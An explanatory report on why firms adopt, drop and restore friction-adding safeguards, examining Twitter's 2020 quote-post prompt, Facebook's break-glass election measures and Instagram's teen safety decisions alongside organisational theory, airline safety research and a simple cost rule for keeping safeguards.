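# How changes in company goals lead firms to adopt, drop and restore safeguards: social platforms and AI developers

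## What a friction-adding safeguard is and how its cost is measured

A friction-adding safeguard is a protective measure that makes some use of a product slower, harder or unavailable, so the firm loses activity, revenue or time. Examples include a messaging app's limit on how often a user can forward a message, a social network's hold on fast-spreading posts until a moderator has looked at them, and an AI developer's delay of a new model until safety tests are finished. These measures compete with growth more directly than most safety work does, and firms have adopted them, dropped them and sometimes restored them as their growth targets, owners and sources of money changed. Social platforms have been doing this for longer than AI developers, who now make similar promises. It is an open question whether the platforms' record predicts what AI developers will do. Answering it requires defining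 a safeguard, measuring its cost, and working out what can be inferred when a firm removes it.

The word "friction" comes from product design. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, use it for design measures that make sharing more cumbersome. An earlier version of their paper, *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), separates friction that impedes users, such as a short quiz they must pass before they can share, from friction that only distracts them, such as a suggestion that interrupts them but leaves every option open. Distraction can be enough to change behaviour. In online experiments that the paper cites, participants who were asked to explain why they judged a headline true or false shared false information less readily than a control group.

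Removing fake accounts, by contrast, adds no friction for genuine users. The firm pays for staff and software, and its reported user total may fall slightly if it had been counting the fakes, but the product is no slower to use. A single policy can combine measures that add friction with measures that don't. Before and after the US election of November 2020, Twitter (now X) put labels on about 300,000 posts that it judged disputed or potentially misleading. The labels themselves added no friction, and most readers could scroll past them. Twitter did add friction to sharing a labelled post by first showing a prompt that warned it might be misleading, as MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* reported. It added more friction to almost 500 of the posts, which readers could see only after clicking through a warning and could share only by adding a comment.

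### Trust and safety work

Most people who design and run such measures work in trust and safety, the teams and rules an online service uses to limit abuse and harm to its users. The field grew quickly after 2016, when a public backlash against technology companies began. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board, partly to protect freedom of expression on its services. Twitter (2021) told shareholders that it had prioritized both product and trust and safety in 2020, when its workforce grew by 14%. Two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, a professional body, in 2021, and a trade association held the first TrustCon, a conference for the profession, in 2022.

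Jackson's *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (2025) reports that layoffs across the industry from late 2022, with Twitter's among the first, shrank trust and safety teams, and that executives came to treat the teams as cost centres. After the 2024 election, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and dropped commitments on fact-checking. Jackson attributes much of this to a long campaign by the American right against content moderation. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) agrees and adds a less obvious cause: the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 turned the work into legal compliance, so platforms could relax wherever the law required little. Practitioners disagree about how the work relates to profit. Jackson quotes two of the twenty whom University of Washington researchers interviewed. One thought a chief executive's job was almost entirely to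 maximise shareholder value, and the other called trust and safety "a profit enabler". Both articles are by writers sympathetic to the field, and neither can really separate political causes from financial ones, since both kinds encouraged cuts in the same years.

### Weakening a safeguard without abolishing it

A company can remove most of a safeguard's effect while keeping the policy in place. The simplest way is to change the default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. An opt-in safeguard is off by default, so it reaches only the people who look for it.

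Thresholds also determine how much a safeguard covers. When Twitter (2020) announced its election measures, the strictest limits applied to misleading posts that came from US political figures or US accounts with more than 100,000 followers, or that got a lot of engagement. Raising the follower threshold to a million would greatly narrow the rule while barely changing its wording. A firm can also confine a measure to some countries, as Twitter did with one rule in the same announcement, or leave it without enough staff. On 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol, the far-right network Gab had one employee to survey the posts of millions of users, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack.

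A company's announcement of a safeguard is poor evidence that it has adopted one. Twitter told the committee that on 6 November 2020 it had added a policy against coded incitement to violence (veiled calls such as "locked and loaded") to its guidance for moderators. But a former member of the team that wrote the policy testified that moderators could not enforce it because the company had not finalised it, and that approval came only after the violence had begun. Better evidence is a measure that operates, from a known date, on users whom an outsider can identify. A firm has dropped a safeguard, at least in part, when a change of default, threshold, coverage or staffing removes the protection from people who had it. It has restored the safeguard when it brings back the same measure, or a close equivalent, for roughly the same people.

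Temporary measures need to be treated separately, because a company that ends one on schedule breaks no promise. Facebook's break-glass measures, for instance, were emergency limits on the spread of content. Ending such a measure can still reveal something about a company's goals if the measure worked and the danger had not passed.

### How a firm measures the cost

Firms judge their products and teams by a few core metrics, such as daily users or time spent. To find out what a safeguard costs, a firm ordinarily switches it on for one randomly chosen group of users, leaves it off for another, and compares the averages:

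cost = (average without the safeguard − average with it) ÷ average without it

If people without the safeguard share ten posts a day and people with it share eight, the safeguard reduces sharing by 20%. Random assignment matters because both groups then experience the same news, holidays and product changes. In a comparison of the same users before and after a launch, those events could also change how much people share.

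The result also depends heavily on the metric. A safeguard that cuts sharing by a fifth may hardly change how many people open the app. The benefits are harder to measure this way because many go to people outside the test, such as someone who would have been the subject of a false rumour. The firm therefore tends to get a precise estimate of the cost but only a vague one of the benefit.

### Twitter's prompt to quote

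On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed how reposting worked for users worldwide. Until then, a user pressed the repost button and confirmed, and the post went to their followers. Now the button opened a box for writing a comment, which would turn the repost into a quote post. Users could still make an ordinary repost by leaving the box empty and pressing send. Twitter acknowledged that the change added "some extra friction". It hoped that people would think about why they were amplifying something and add their own thoughts, and it promised to keep the change at least until the end of election week and then reassess.

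Twitter (2020) reported in November that reposts had fallen 23% and quote posts had risen 26%, while the two combined had fallen 20%. These figures are consistent only if about 94 of every 100 shares before the change were plain reposts and 6 were quotes. Afterwards, there were about 72 reposts and 8 quotes, a net loss of 20 shares and a gain of fewer than two quotes. Twitter later reported that 45% of the additional quotes consisted of a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters, so the change added about one comment of at least 25 characters for every 200 original shares.

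Twitter did not explain how it calculated these percentages. A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because the prompt ran worldwide during an election. Part of the fall may also have come from confusion, as Engadget (2020) reported that many users did not realise they could still repost without a comment.

Outside researchers have since studied the change as a natural experiment, in which an event the researchers did not arrange takes the place of random assignment. In *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the prompt made people more deliberative. They drew a random sample of US accounts, kept the 82,617 that had posted between August 2020 and January 2021, and grouped each user's posts by whether they came before, during or after the prompt. They used statistical models to compare each user's behaviour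 with that user's earlier behaviour, which removes stable differences between people. Software classifiers scored whether the quote posts gave reasons, moved a discussion forward, responded to others, or showed respect or incivility. The researchers also measured how long users took to quote a post, how much they wrote, and the length of the posts they quoted.

Users took slightly longer, but the other results went against Twitter's hopes. The average comment shrank from about 71 characters to 67, and quotes scored slightly lower for giving reasons, responding to others and respect. Only people who had quoted often before the change moved in the intended direction relative to everyone else, writing longer comments with more reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt complicated reposting without making it more thoughtful.

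That conclusion is probably right, though the study is weaker than its sample size suggests. It had no comparison group without the prompt, and users may have taken longer to quote because election feeds were crowded or because the prompt added a step. The study's "during" period ran from 23 October to 28 December, but Twitter ran the prompt from 20 October to 16 December, so the period includes twelve days of ordinary reposting. The classifiers marked about 0.01% of posts as uncivil, which seems implausibly low for Twitter in an election season. The falling average also need not mean that anyone wrote worse comments than before. Users in the sample went from 0.70 quotes a day to 1.10, and many perfunctory extra quotes would lower the average even if people still wrote just as many thoughtful ones. Raw before-and-after figures can also mislead, since reposts per user rose from 5.72 a day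 to 5.99, and the fall of about 22% appears only in the model that compares users with themselves.

The prompt was also meant to slow misleading information. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, followed more than 160,000 posts by US news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced the sharing of news and visits to the outlets' own websites. Morales gave the figures in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023). Reposts of news outlets fell by over 15% on average. Left-leaning outlets lost more than 20% and right-leaning ones 5%, because conservative users changed their behaviour less. Outlets where misinformation is more common lost no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less, so the prompt slowed false news only by slowing news in general.

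### What a removal can show about motive

Twitter removed the prompt on 16 December 2020, explaining correctly that it had not appeared to increase context. The prompt had also reduced total sharing by a fifth. A firm that cared only about activity would have removed it, and so would a firm that cared only about the quality of discussion, so an outsider cannot tell from the removal alone which kind of firm Twitter was. The same difficulty arises with the many safeguards that reduce activity and work less well than hoped.

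The company's own explanations are of limited help. In November, Twitter presented the 20% fall in sharing as the way the prompt reduced the spread of misleading information. Five weeks later, in the December statement that Engadget quoted, it treated the same fall as a drawback that had "offset" the rise in quotes. The change is suggestive, but a company may honestly change its mind about what it was trying to achieve.

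Internal documents and sworn testimony are better evidence, and they can suggest unexpected motives. Twitter employees told the January 6th committee's staff that fear of political reprisals had paralysed the company. They said an executive was reluctant to enforce the policy on coded incitement because the executive knew it would overwhelmingly affect President Trump's supporters. Revenue plays no part in that explanation. The source is a draft, the employees were inferring a superior's reasons, and the safeguard was a different one from the quote prompt. Still, assuming that platforms weaken safeguards for money would have led to the wrong explanation in this case.

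Timing is easier to establish than motive, but it is also easy to read too much into it. It is the most informative when a company removes a safeguard soon after gaining a new target, owner or source of money, and nothing new has emerged about whether the safeguard works. The quote prompt does not fit that description, because Twitter had announced it as temporary and kept it for six weeks after the vote. Some evidence could support a commercial explanation. Twitter told shareholders in February 2021 that the election changes it had discontinued had together had a "small but measurable negative impact" on its count of daily users who could be shown advertising, though it called the effort well worth it. That count was 192 million for the quarter, while analysts had expected 193.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter beats sales estimates but warns of slowing user growth*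 (2021). But the analysts' disappointment came eight weeks after the removal. The removal date also needs care, because Twitter gave it as 12 November in the shareholder letter, contradicting its own blog.

The most useful evidence in this case comes from comparing the prompt with the other measures that Twitter ran alongside it.

| Measure | Effect that Twitter reported | What Twitter did next |
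|---|---|---|
| Prompt to quote instead of reposting | Sharing down 20%; most added quotes very short | Kept it in November, removed it in December |
| No recommendations of posts that strangers had written and contacts had liked | No significant change in misinformation | Brought the recommendations back in November |
| Only trending topics with added context in the "For You" tab (US only) | Significant fall in user reports; fewer topics to show | Turned the requirement into a priority |
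| Warning before sharing a post with a misleading-information label | Quoting of labelled posts down 29% | Kept it |

The first two measures achieved little for their cost, and their removal is ambiguous in the same way. The rule on trending topics worked, by Twitter's own account, and users reported significantly fewer trends and posts. Twitter loosened it anyway, saying that it limited the number and breadth of topics and made the tab less relevant to many people. Ineffectiveness cannot explain that decision, so some cost in use must have counted, although "less relevant" may describe a loss to readers as much as to Twitter.

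The warning that Twitter kept had evidence of benefit too, but it applied only to labelled posts, which made up 0.2% of posts about the election. Twitter also kept a prompt, first tested in 2020, that asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before sending it. It later published a peer-reviewed study of more than 200,000 of these prompts, which reported lasting good effects. Most users would rarely, if ever, have seen either the warning or the prompt.

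## How a firm's goals decide which safeguards it keeps

A firm may run a safeguard for years and then remove it, even though the safeguard reduces activity no more than it always did. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argue that a firm has several conflicting goals, that its managers deal with them in turn, and that the result that counts as success keeps changing. An economist who treats the firm as a single decision-maker with one lasting aim, profit, would instead explain the removal by looking for a change in the market. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, traces this research to their complaint that standard economics neglected the limits that institutions and human thinking place on what firms do.

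### Conflicting goals and moving targets

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of managers, staff and shareholders who want different things and keep renegotiating whose aims come first. At a social network, the growth team wants more daily users, the sales team wants more advertising, and the trust and safety team wants less abuse. Managers have a rough minimum for each goal and turn to whichever goal is below its minimum. They don't work out how many daily users a given fall in abuse is worth. Spare money and staff make this easier, because each team can have most of what it wants and the conflict stays hidden. When growth slows, the spare resources disappear and the teams have to compete.

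Each minimum is an aspiration level, the result a firm treats as the line between success and failure on a goal. A simple formula describes how it moves:

A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

A(t) is this year's aspiration level, A(t−1) is last year's, and P(t−1) is last year's actual performance. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that managers are slow to revise their expectations. If a is 0.6 and a network aimed for 10% more users last year but gained 20%, its new aspiration level is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14%. Growth of 12% this year would then fall short, although it would have beaten last year's target. If growth stays at 12%, the aspiration level falls to 13.2% and then to about 12.7%, without ever reaching 12%. One exceptional year can therefore leave the managers of a healthy firm trying to close a shortfall for a long time. Cyert and March's fuller version also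 includes a term for the results of comparable firms, so a rival's good year can create a shortfall too.

The formula is only approximate, since a chief executive can announce a target that has little to do with last year's results, but it explains why missing one goal can hurt another. Managers have limited time, and when they miss a target, they look for a remedy, usually close to the problem. A team that is short of daily users will look at whatever reduces daily use. A safeguard that adds friction is easy to find, because the firm has probably measured precisely how much it reduces use. Nobody does a similar search for a safety goal that seems to have been met. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of how organisations learn from failure, rests on the similar idea that failures people put down to human error leave little attention for anything else.

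Drug companies provide some evidence that firms pursue their goals in turn. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) draws its theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and tests it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of the companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or adding a prominent new warning to its label. *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) reports that these companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. The effect faded with time. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well on safety and on its other goals.

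The swing towards safety may be partly due to regulators, who can demand new trials after a drug proves dangerous, and it would fade anyway once those trials ended. The study also covers only safety and one other goal. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, pointed out that earlier research on how firms divide their attention had never covered more than two goals, and most large companies have many more.

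### Drift, and production against protection

Cyert and March's theory suits a safeguard that managers remove after missing a target, but many safeguards weaken without anyone deciding that they should. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, tried to explain how in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place in a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, and small everyday variations in how people do their jobs eventually carry it across.

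Extra layers of protection don't necessarily make a system safer. When several defences guard against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, so people trying to save money gradually weaken them all. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the operation had allowed excess passengers and cargo, put crews under time pressure and changed the docking procedure. Each decision made sense within its own part of the operation, but nobody could see their combined effect. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter this erosion, but only for as long as they continued. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them.

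This account is an important addition to the coalition theory because it explains how safety can erode without a missed target or a manager willing to trade safety for growth. Its weakness is that Rasmussen worked backwards from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Nearly every organisation has cut some corners, so an investigator who starts from an accident will almost always find a drift that led to it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of his theory, reproduces the drift, but this confirms only that his assumptions lead to his conclusion. In 1978 the US government stopped controlling many of the airlines' commercial decisions, and competition increased. If competition makes firms less safe, as his theory holds, accidents should have become more common, but *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found no increase in accident risk. Rasmussen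 could plausibly reply that safety regulators were still counteracting this pressure, but that reply makes his theory hard to refute.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, described a similar tension between production and protection. Work Safety Hub's *Beyond Ordinary Part 2* summarises his view that all production exposes people to some hazard, and that layers of protection stand between the hazard and the people it could harm. Reason argued that protection should grow with production, because too much protection for the amount of production can bankrupt a firm and too little can end in catastrophe. But managers see production figures every day, while the only result of successful protection is that no accident happens. After a long period without accidents, protection looks like waste, so managers cut some of it to increase production, until an accident frightens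 them into restoring it. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) adds that an organisation's culture can open gaps in several defences at once because it affects all of them.

Reason's distinctive point is that firms get different feedback on the two goals. This fits social platforms well, because they estimate the costs of a safeguard precisely and its benefits vaguely. His account also predicts that firms will restore protection after an accident, as the drug companies did. He may have been wrong, though, to assume that the two goals compete. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* (2015) describes a rival school of thought, which holds that safety and effectiveness support each other, and relates the disagreement to whether firms manage the two together. A safeguard that adds friction puts the goals in conflict in the short run, by definition. Over a longer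 period, users and advertisers may stay with a service because it is less unpleasant, which would offset some or all of the safeguard's cost.

### What happened at airlines

Researchers have tested the link between money and safety in several settings, including workplace injuries at firms under pressure to meet earnings forecasts and patient care after private equity takeovers. Airlines are especially useful to study because US carriers must publish their finances and investigators record every accident.

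Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in one year to predict its accidents in the next, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the profit figure. Her model accounted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions that affected every airline in a given year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean about 3.2 accidents per million departures instead of 3.4.

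That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. That comparison rules out the possibility that some airlines are both profitable and safe because they have good managers. The effect was strongest among small carriers, and she found no clear effect on accidents among the six largest. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that regulators might watch them more closely.

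Later international studies give mixed support. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) also found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines, using data on 110 carriers in 26 countries. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, found the same pattern in data from 70 countries. After they added data on boards and chief executives, the estimated effect of profit shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. That could mean good governance produces both profit and safety. But board data existed for only 107 airlines, and the number of observations fell from 2,350 to 489. If those airlines were mostly large carriers, Rose's results would suggest little effect even without the governance data.

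A 2013 study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, with 915 accidents and 5,829 less serious incidents. Madsen compared each airline's profits with its aspiration level, a target based on its own recent performance. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its target. For every 10% that its result differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), Madsen attributed this to people taking a few more risks when a target is within reach and they might miss it. He also called the effect very small, and the accidents he counted ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane.

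Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD studied how many planes airlines around the world sold after accidents that damaged an aircraft beyond repair. They counted sales because replacing a distrusted model is an expensive way to improve safety. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports the results of their 2019 study. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55% and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable. Gaba and Greve argue that managers give priority to whichever goal matters more for survival, and a struggling airline may not survive another crash. Another possible explanation is that passengers desert a weak airline faster after a crash,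 leaving it with planes it no longer needs.

The three studies' findings differ most for firms in serious financial trouble. Rose's estimates imply that an airline whose profits collapse will have more accidents, while Madsen's imply that it will have fewer than one just short of its target. Rose measured profit and Madsen measured distance from a target, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Rose compared each airline with its own average and so also measured how far it was from its usual results. However, she assumed that risk changes steadily in one direction as profit rises, so she could not have found that risk peaks at intermediate profits. The studies also cover different decades.

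Gaba and Greve's result is easier to reconcile with Rose's. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve says that the top managers who sell aircraft know what another accident would do to the firm, while people further down, told to save money, may do so in ways that make flying slightly less safe. An airline could replace its planes and still become more dangerous. A platform could also become less safe if its chief executive announces new protections after a scandal while product teams weaken old ones to meet growth targets.

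### The keep-or-drop rule

These theories and findings suggest a simple comparison between what a safeguard costs a firm and what it saves the firm. A firm drops a safeguard when

v × g > b + p × H

The left side is the cost of keeping the safeguard, where g is the activity lost to the safeguard and v is the value the firm now sets on each unit of activity. On the right side, b is the safeguard's commercial benefit, such as advertisers who prefer a cleaner service. H is what the harm would cost the firm in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and p is the added chance of that harm if the firm drops the safeguard. All the amounts must cover the same period.

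In an invented example, a safeguard lowers activity by two percentage points, has a commercial benefit of $5 million, and reduces the chance of a scandal by 10 percentage points. The scandal would cost the firm $300 million. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Invented situation | Cost of keeping it (v × g) | What it saves the firm (b + p × H) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year: a point of activity is worth $10m | $20m | $35m | Keep |
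| Growth shortfall: a point is worth $30m | $60m | $35m | Drop |
| Shortfall continues, but p rises to 30% | $60m | $95m | Restore |
| Ordinary year, but users can leave for a rival without the safeguard, so g is 4 | $40m | $35m | Drop |
| Shortfall, but every rival has the same safeguard, so g is 1 | $30m | $35m | Keep |

In the first two rows, the safeguard works equally well and reduces activity by the same amount. Only the value the firm places on activity differs, and the firm drops the safeguard once it values a point of activity at more than $17.5 million. During the shortfall, the firm restores the safeguard if p exceeds about 18%. In practice p would have to rise further, because a firm that has dismissed the staff who ran a safeguard must pay to rebuild the team.

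Each theory concerns a different part of the rule. A missed growth target raises v. Reason and Rasmussen would expect managers to underestimate p after a quiet period. Madsen's result suggests that v is highest just short of a target, when a little more activity would be enough to meet it. Gaba and Greve's result suggests that financial weakness also raises H, since a scandal that a rich firm would survive could destroy a poor one. Poor performance therefore raises both sides of the rule, and the rule alone is not enough to predict which will rise more. Anyone who estimates v and p only after seeing what the firm did can make the rule fit any decision. The rule is a useful test only when evidence from before the decision, such as bonus plans, growth targets or the firm's own experiments, shows which quantity changed.

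The size of g also matters. The rule predicts that Twitter would keep its warning on labelled posts, for which g was tiny, and drop its prompt to quote. The simpler explanation that Twitter kept what worked predicts the same thing.

The most serious omission is harm to other people. If the invented scandal did $1 billion of damage in total, a 10% chance of it would cost society $100 million on average, far more than the $60 million of activity at stake in the shortfall. The firm would still drop the safeguard, because it would bear only $300 million of the damage. Rose made the related point that an airline may invest less in safety than its passengers would want when it knows more about its safety than they do. Airlines probably still have stronger commercial reasons to be careful than platforms do, because an airline that has a crash loses a plane and frightens its customers. A platform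 may lose very little when a false rumour on its service leads to violence against someone who has never used it.

The rule also omits motives other than profit. Owners may accept a loss to remove a safeguard they consider censorship or to keep one they believe in. Politics can matter more than revenue, as the testimony about Twitter's policy on coded incitement suggested. Counting political reprisals as part of H and an owner's satisfaction as part of b would make the rule fit any decision, so it could no longer predict what a firm will do. Habit matters too. Cyert and March thought that firms mostly follow standard procedures, so a firm may keep a safeguard that is no longer useful, or leave one off long after the danger has returned, because nobody has repeated the calculation.

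Rivals affect the rule's result only through g, as the last two rows of the table show, so g can change when rivals adopt or drop the safeguard. If a firm measures how much it loses from a safeguard while its competitors also have it, it will underestimate how much it would lose as the only firm still using it.

### Company age and stage

Two common explanations of a company's conduct confuse its age with things that tend to come with age, such as slower growth, new shareholders and more regulation. In one, founders have ideals that fade as the company grows and takes on investors. In the other, which makes the opposite prediction, start-ups grow recklessly and become careful once they have something to lose. A better test would be whether age affects conduct even when a company's goals stay the same.

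Age alone cannot explain why the drug companies turned towards safety after an error and later away from it, because companies only get older. UT Austin News lists reasons for the shift away that can arise at any age, including staff turnover, reorganisation, tension with investors and new executives.

Experience seems to have some effect of its own on safety, at least for airlines. Rose measured each carrier's experience by the total distance it had flown since 1954. With profit held constant, an extra 2.5 billion miles was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents, and more experienced airlines also had fewer fatal accidents. She found no clear effect on accidents overall, and the figure for incidents depends partly on how willing airlines were to report them. Khadivar and colleagues cite earlier research in which newly founded airlines had worse safety records than established ones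 in the early 1990s. These findings fit the idea that new firms are reckless slightly better than the idea that firms start out idealistic and become less so, but inexperience is enough to explain them, since a new airline may want safety just as much as an established one and be worse at achieving it.

In the data that Khadivar and colleagues collected, airlines whose chief executives had served longer also had fewer accidents, although the result was weaker once the model included the other variables. A new chief executive can change the goals of a company of any age, and may do so long before its staff forget how to run its safeguards.

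## Growth targets: Facebook and Instagram

Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook since he co-founded it in 2004, so a change of owner or chief executive cannot explain why the company (renamed Meta in 2021) has adopted, dropped and restored safeguards. Pressure to meet growth targets is a more likely cause. It is a good explanation for why Instagram was slow to protect teenagers, but a much weaker one for when Facebook ended its emergency election measures.

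### How a target reaches a safeguard

Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it earns more when more people use its apps for longer. Much of the public evidence about its targets comes from lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The most detailed account is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six school districts argued that their claims against Meta and other platforms should go to trial. It quotes internal documents and sworn depositions, but the districts' lawyers chose the quotations, and their account of Meta's motives is an allegation.

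According to the brief, a 2016 document set a goal of increasing time spent by 12%, which Zuckerberg confirmed in his deposition. After the goal was set, he suggested making teenagers' time the top goal for 2017. Goals like these become core metrics for particular teams. Joshua Simons, a research scientist at the company from 2018 to 2022, testified that the company gave bonuses to teams that significantly raised engagement.

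A safety team works on the same product as other teams but has different goals. When it proposes a change, the company estimates or tests how the change would affect the metrics that other teams have to raise. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, told a jury in August 2026 that if a safety feature caused a large fall in these metrics, several levels of managers would have to report and explain it to their superiors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*). A manager could avoid having to do this by not launching the feature.

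Meta also limited how much a change could damage safety. The plaintiffs' brief cites a document that let engineers change the ranking algorithm as long as safety metrics worsened by no more than 0.1% for users in general, or 0.24% for teenagers. Such a limit applies to one change at a time, so it does little to prevent the gradual drift that Rasmussen described. In the first half of 2021, 17 of more than 100 launches for Reels, Instagram's short-video service, damaged safety metrics. The brief doesn't give the size of the damage, but 17 changes that each reached the limit for teenagers would together worsen their safety metrics by about 4%.

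Meta denies that it puts growth first. It argues in *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that leaving people unprotected would be bad for business, because teenagers who encounter bullying or unwanted advances will leave for a competitor. Keeping those teenagers is the commercial benefit, b, in the keep-or-drop rule. This benefit is real but harder to measure than a fall in daily users.

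### Facebook's break-glass measures

Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, designed 63 emergency "break-glass" measures for the US election of November 2020. Staff of the January 6 Select Committee wrote in their draft report that many of the measures slowed growth, which caused friction between the civic integrity team and other teams. Executives delayed or weakened some measures but approved a robust set before the vote. Facebook added more in the days after it, as false claims of fraud spread and its count of violence and incitement rose by as much as 45%, according to some estimates.

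Several measures reduced how widely Facebook distributed a post. The company uses classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, and these estimates are often uncertain. A cautious system acts only on posts whose estimate is above a high threshold, say 90%. *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a different method, which Jackson learned about while helping to write the draft report. Facebook cut a post's distribution in proportion to the estimate, so a post with an estimated 30% chance of being incitement lost 30% of its distribution.

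This method reaches far more harmful posts, but it also penalises harmless ones. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, 300 of every 1,000 posts it scores at 30% break the rule and 700 don't, but all 1,000 lose the same share of their audience. According to Jackson, internal messages suggested that the method was highly effective, but only if Facebook acted on low scores as well as high ones. Executives hesitated to act on low scores but gradually agreed to.

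Facebook also rated publishers for what it called "news ecosystem quality" and demoted those with low ratings. Low-rated publishers accounted for up to 70% of the material from Facebook pages that sought to delegitimise the election, according to the committee's staff.

Other measures slowed the growth of groups. Facebook capped the invitations a member could send at 100 a day, then lowered the cap to 30 as it faced a growing number of "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that the election had been stolen from President Trump. The groups grew substantially anyway, and 0.3% of their members sent 30% of the invitations, according to an internal report described in Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. Facebook also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because it struggled to tell whether very new groups were political.

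Jackson found descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures in public documents. The table gives the known dates for some of those, along with the cap on invitations.

| Measure | After the election | After 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion in proportion to the classifier's confidence | Off in early December | Restored; no published end date |
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | Off on 30 November | Restored, then off at the end of January |
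| Demotion of low-rated news publishers | Mostly off | Restored briefly |
| Demotion of videos from low-rated publishers | Stayed on | Still on when Meta gave the committee its list |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false claims | Off in December | Restored temporarily |
| No recommendations of groups under 21 days old | Stayed on | No known end date by October 2024 |
| Cap on invitations to groups | Stayed on | No published end date |

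Jackson was writing before Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, so the exclusion of new groups may since have gone.

Published accounts of the measures conflict. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes all 63 as changes to the news feed, but they included limits on groups. According to the Associated Press report in The Inquirer, *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an internal spreadsheet showed that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 at some point after the election. The committee's staff, who had a full list with dates, counted at least 34 that Facebook ended after its target date of 8 December. The figure of 22 may cover only the measures that Facebook used again on 6 January. Even if Facebook ended 34, it may have kept the other 29, and its staff extended several measures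 against incitement more than once because they were worried about violence in comments.

On 6 January, rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook's managers held emergency meetings later that day and approved further measures, including limits on how fast certain videos could spread.

### Why Facebook ended the measures

Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the civic integrity team who gave internal documents to Congress and regulators, said that Facebook turned the measures off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, replied for the company in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021). He wrote that the measures were temporary responses to specific signals, such as a spike in posts that users reported. He said Facebook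 had turned some off gradually as the signals returned to normal and left many on until the inauguration on 20 January 2021.

The committee's draft supports part of this. Facebook's measures of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels by the start of December, when the company felt able to begin the rollback. But Rosen also wrote that Facebook had expected a disputed result and had planned its whole strategy to last through the inauguration. It stopped demoting posts about voter fraud seven weeks before the inauguration, while Trump was still disputing the result and Stop the Steal groups were growing. Facebook seems to have watched for violent posts and underestimated the movement organising around claims of fraud. It broke up the civic integrity team in the same weeks.

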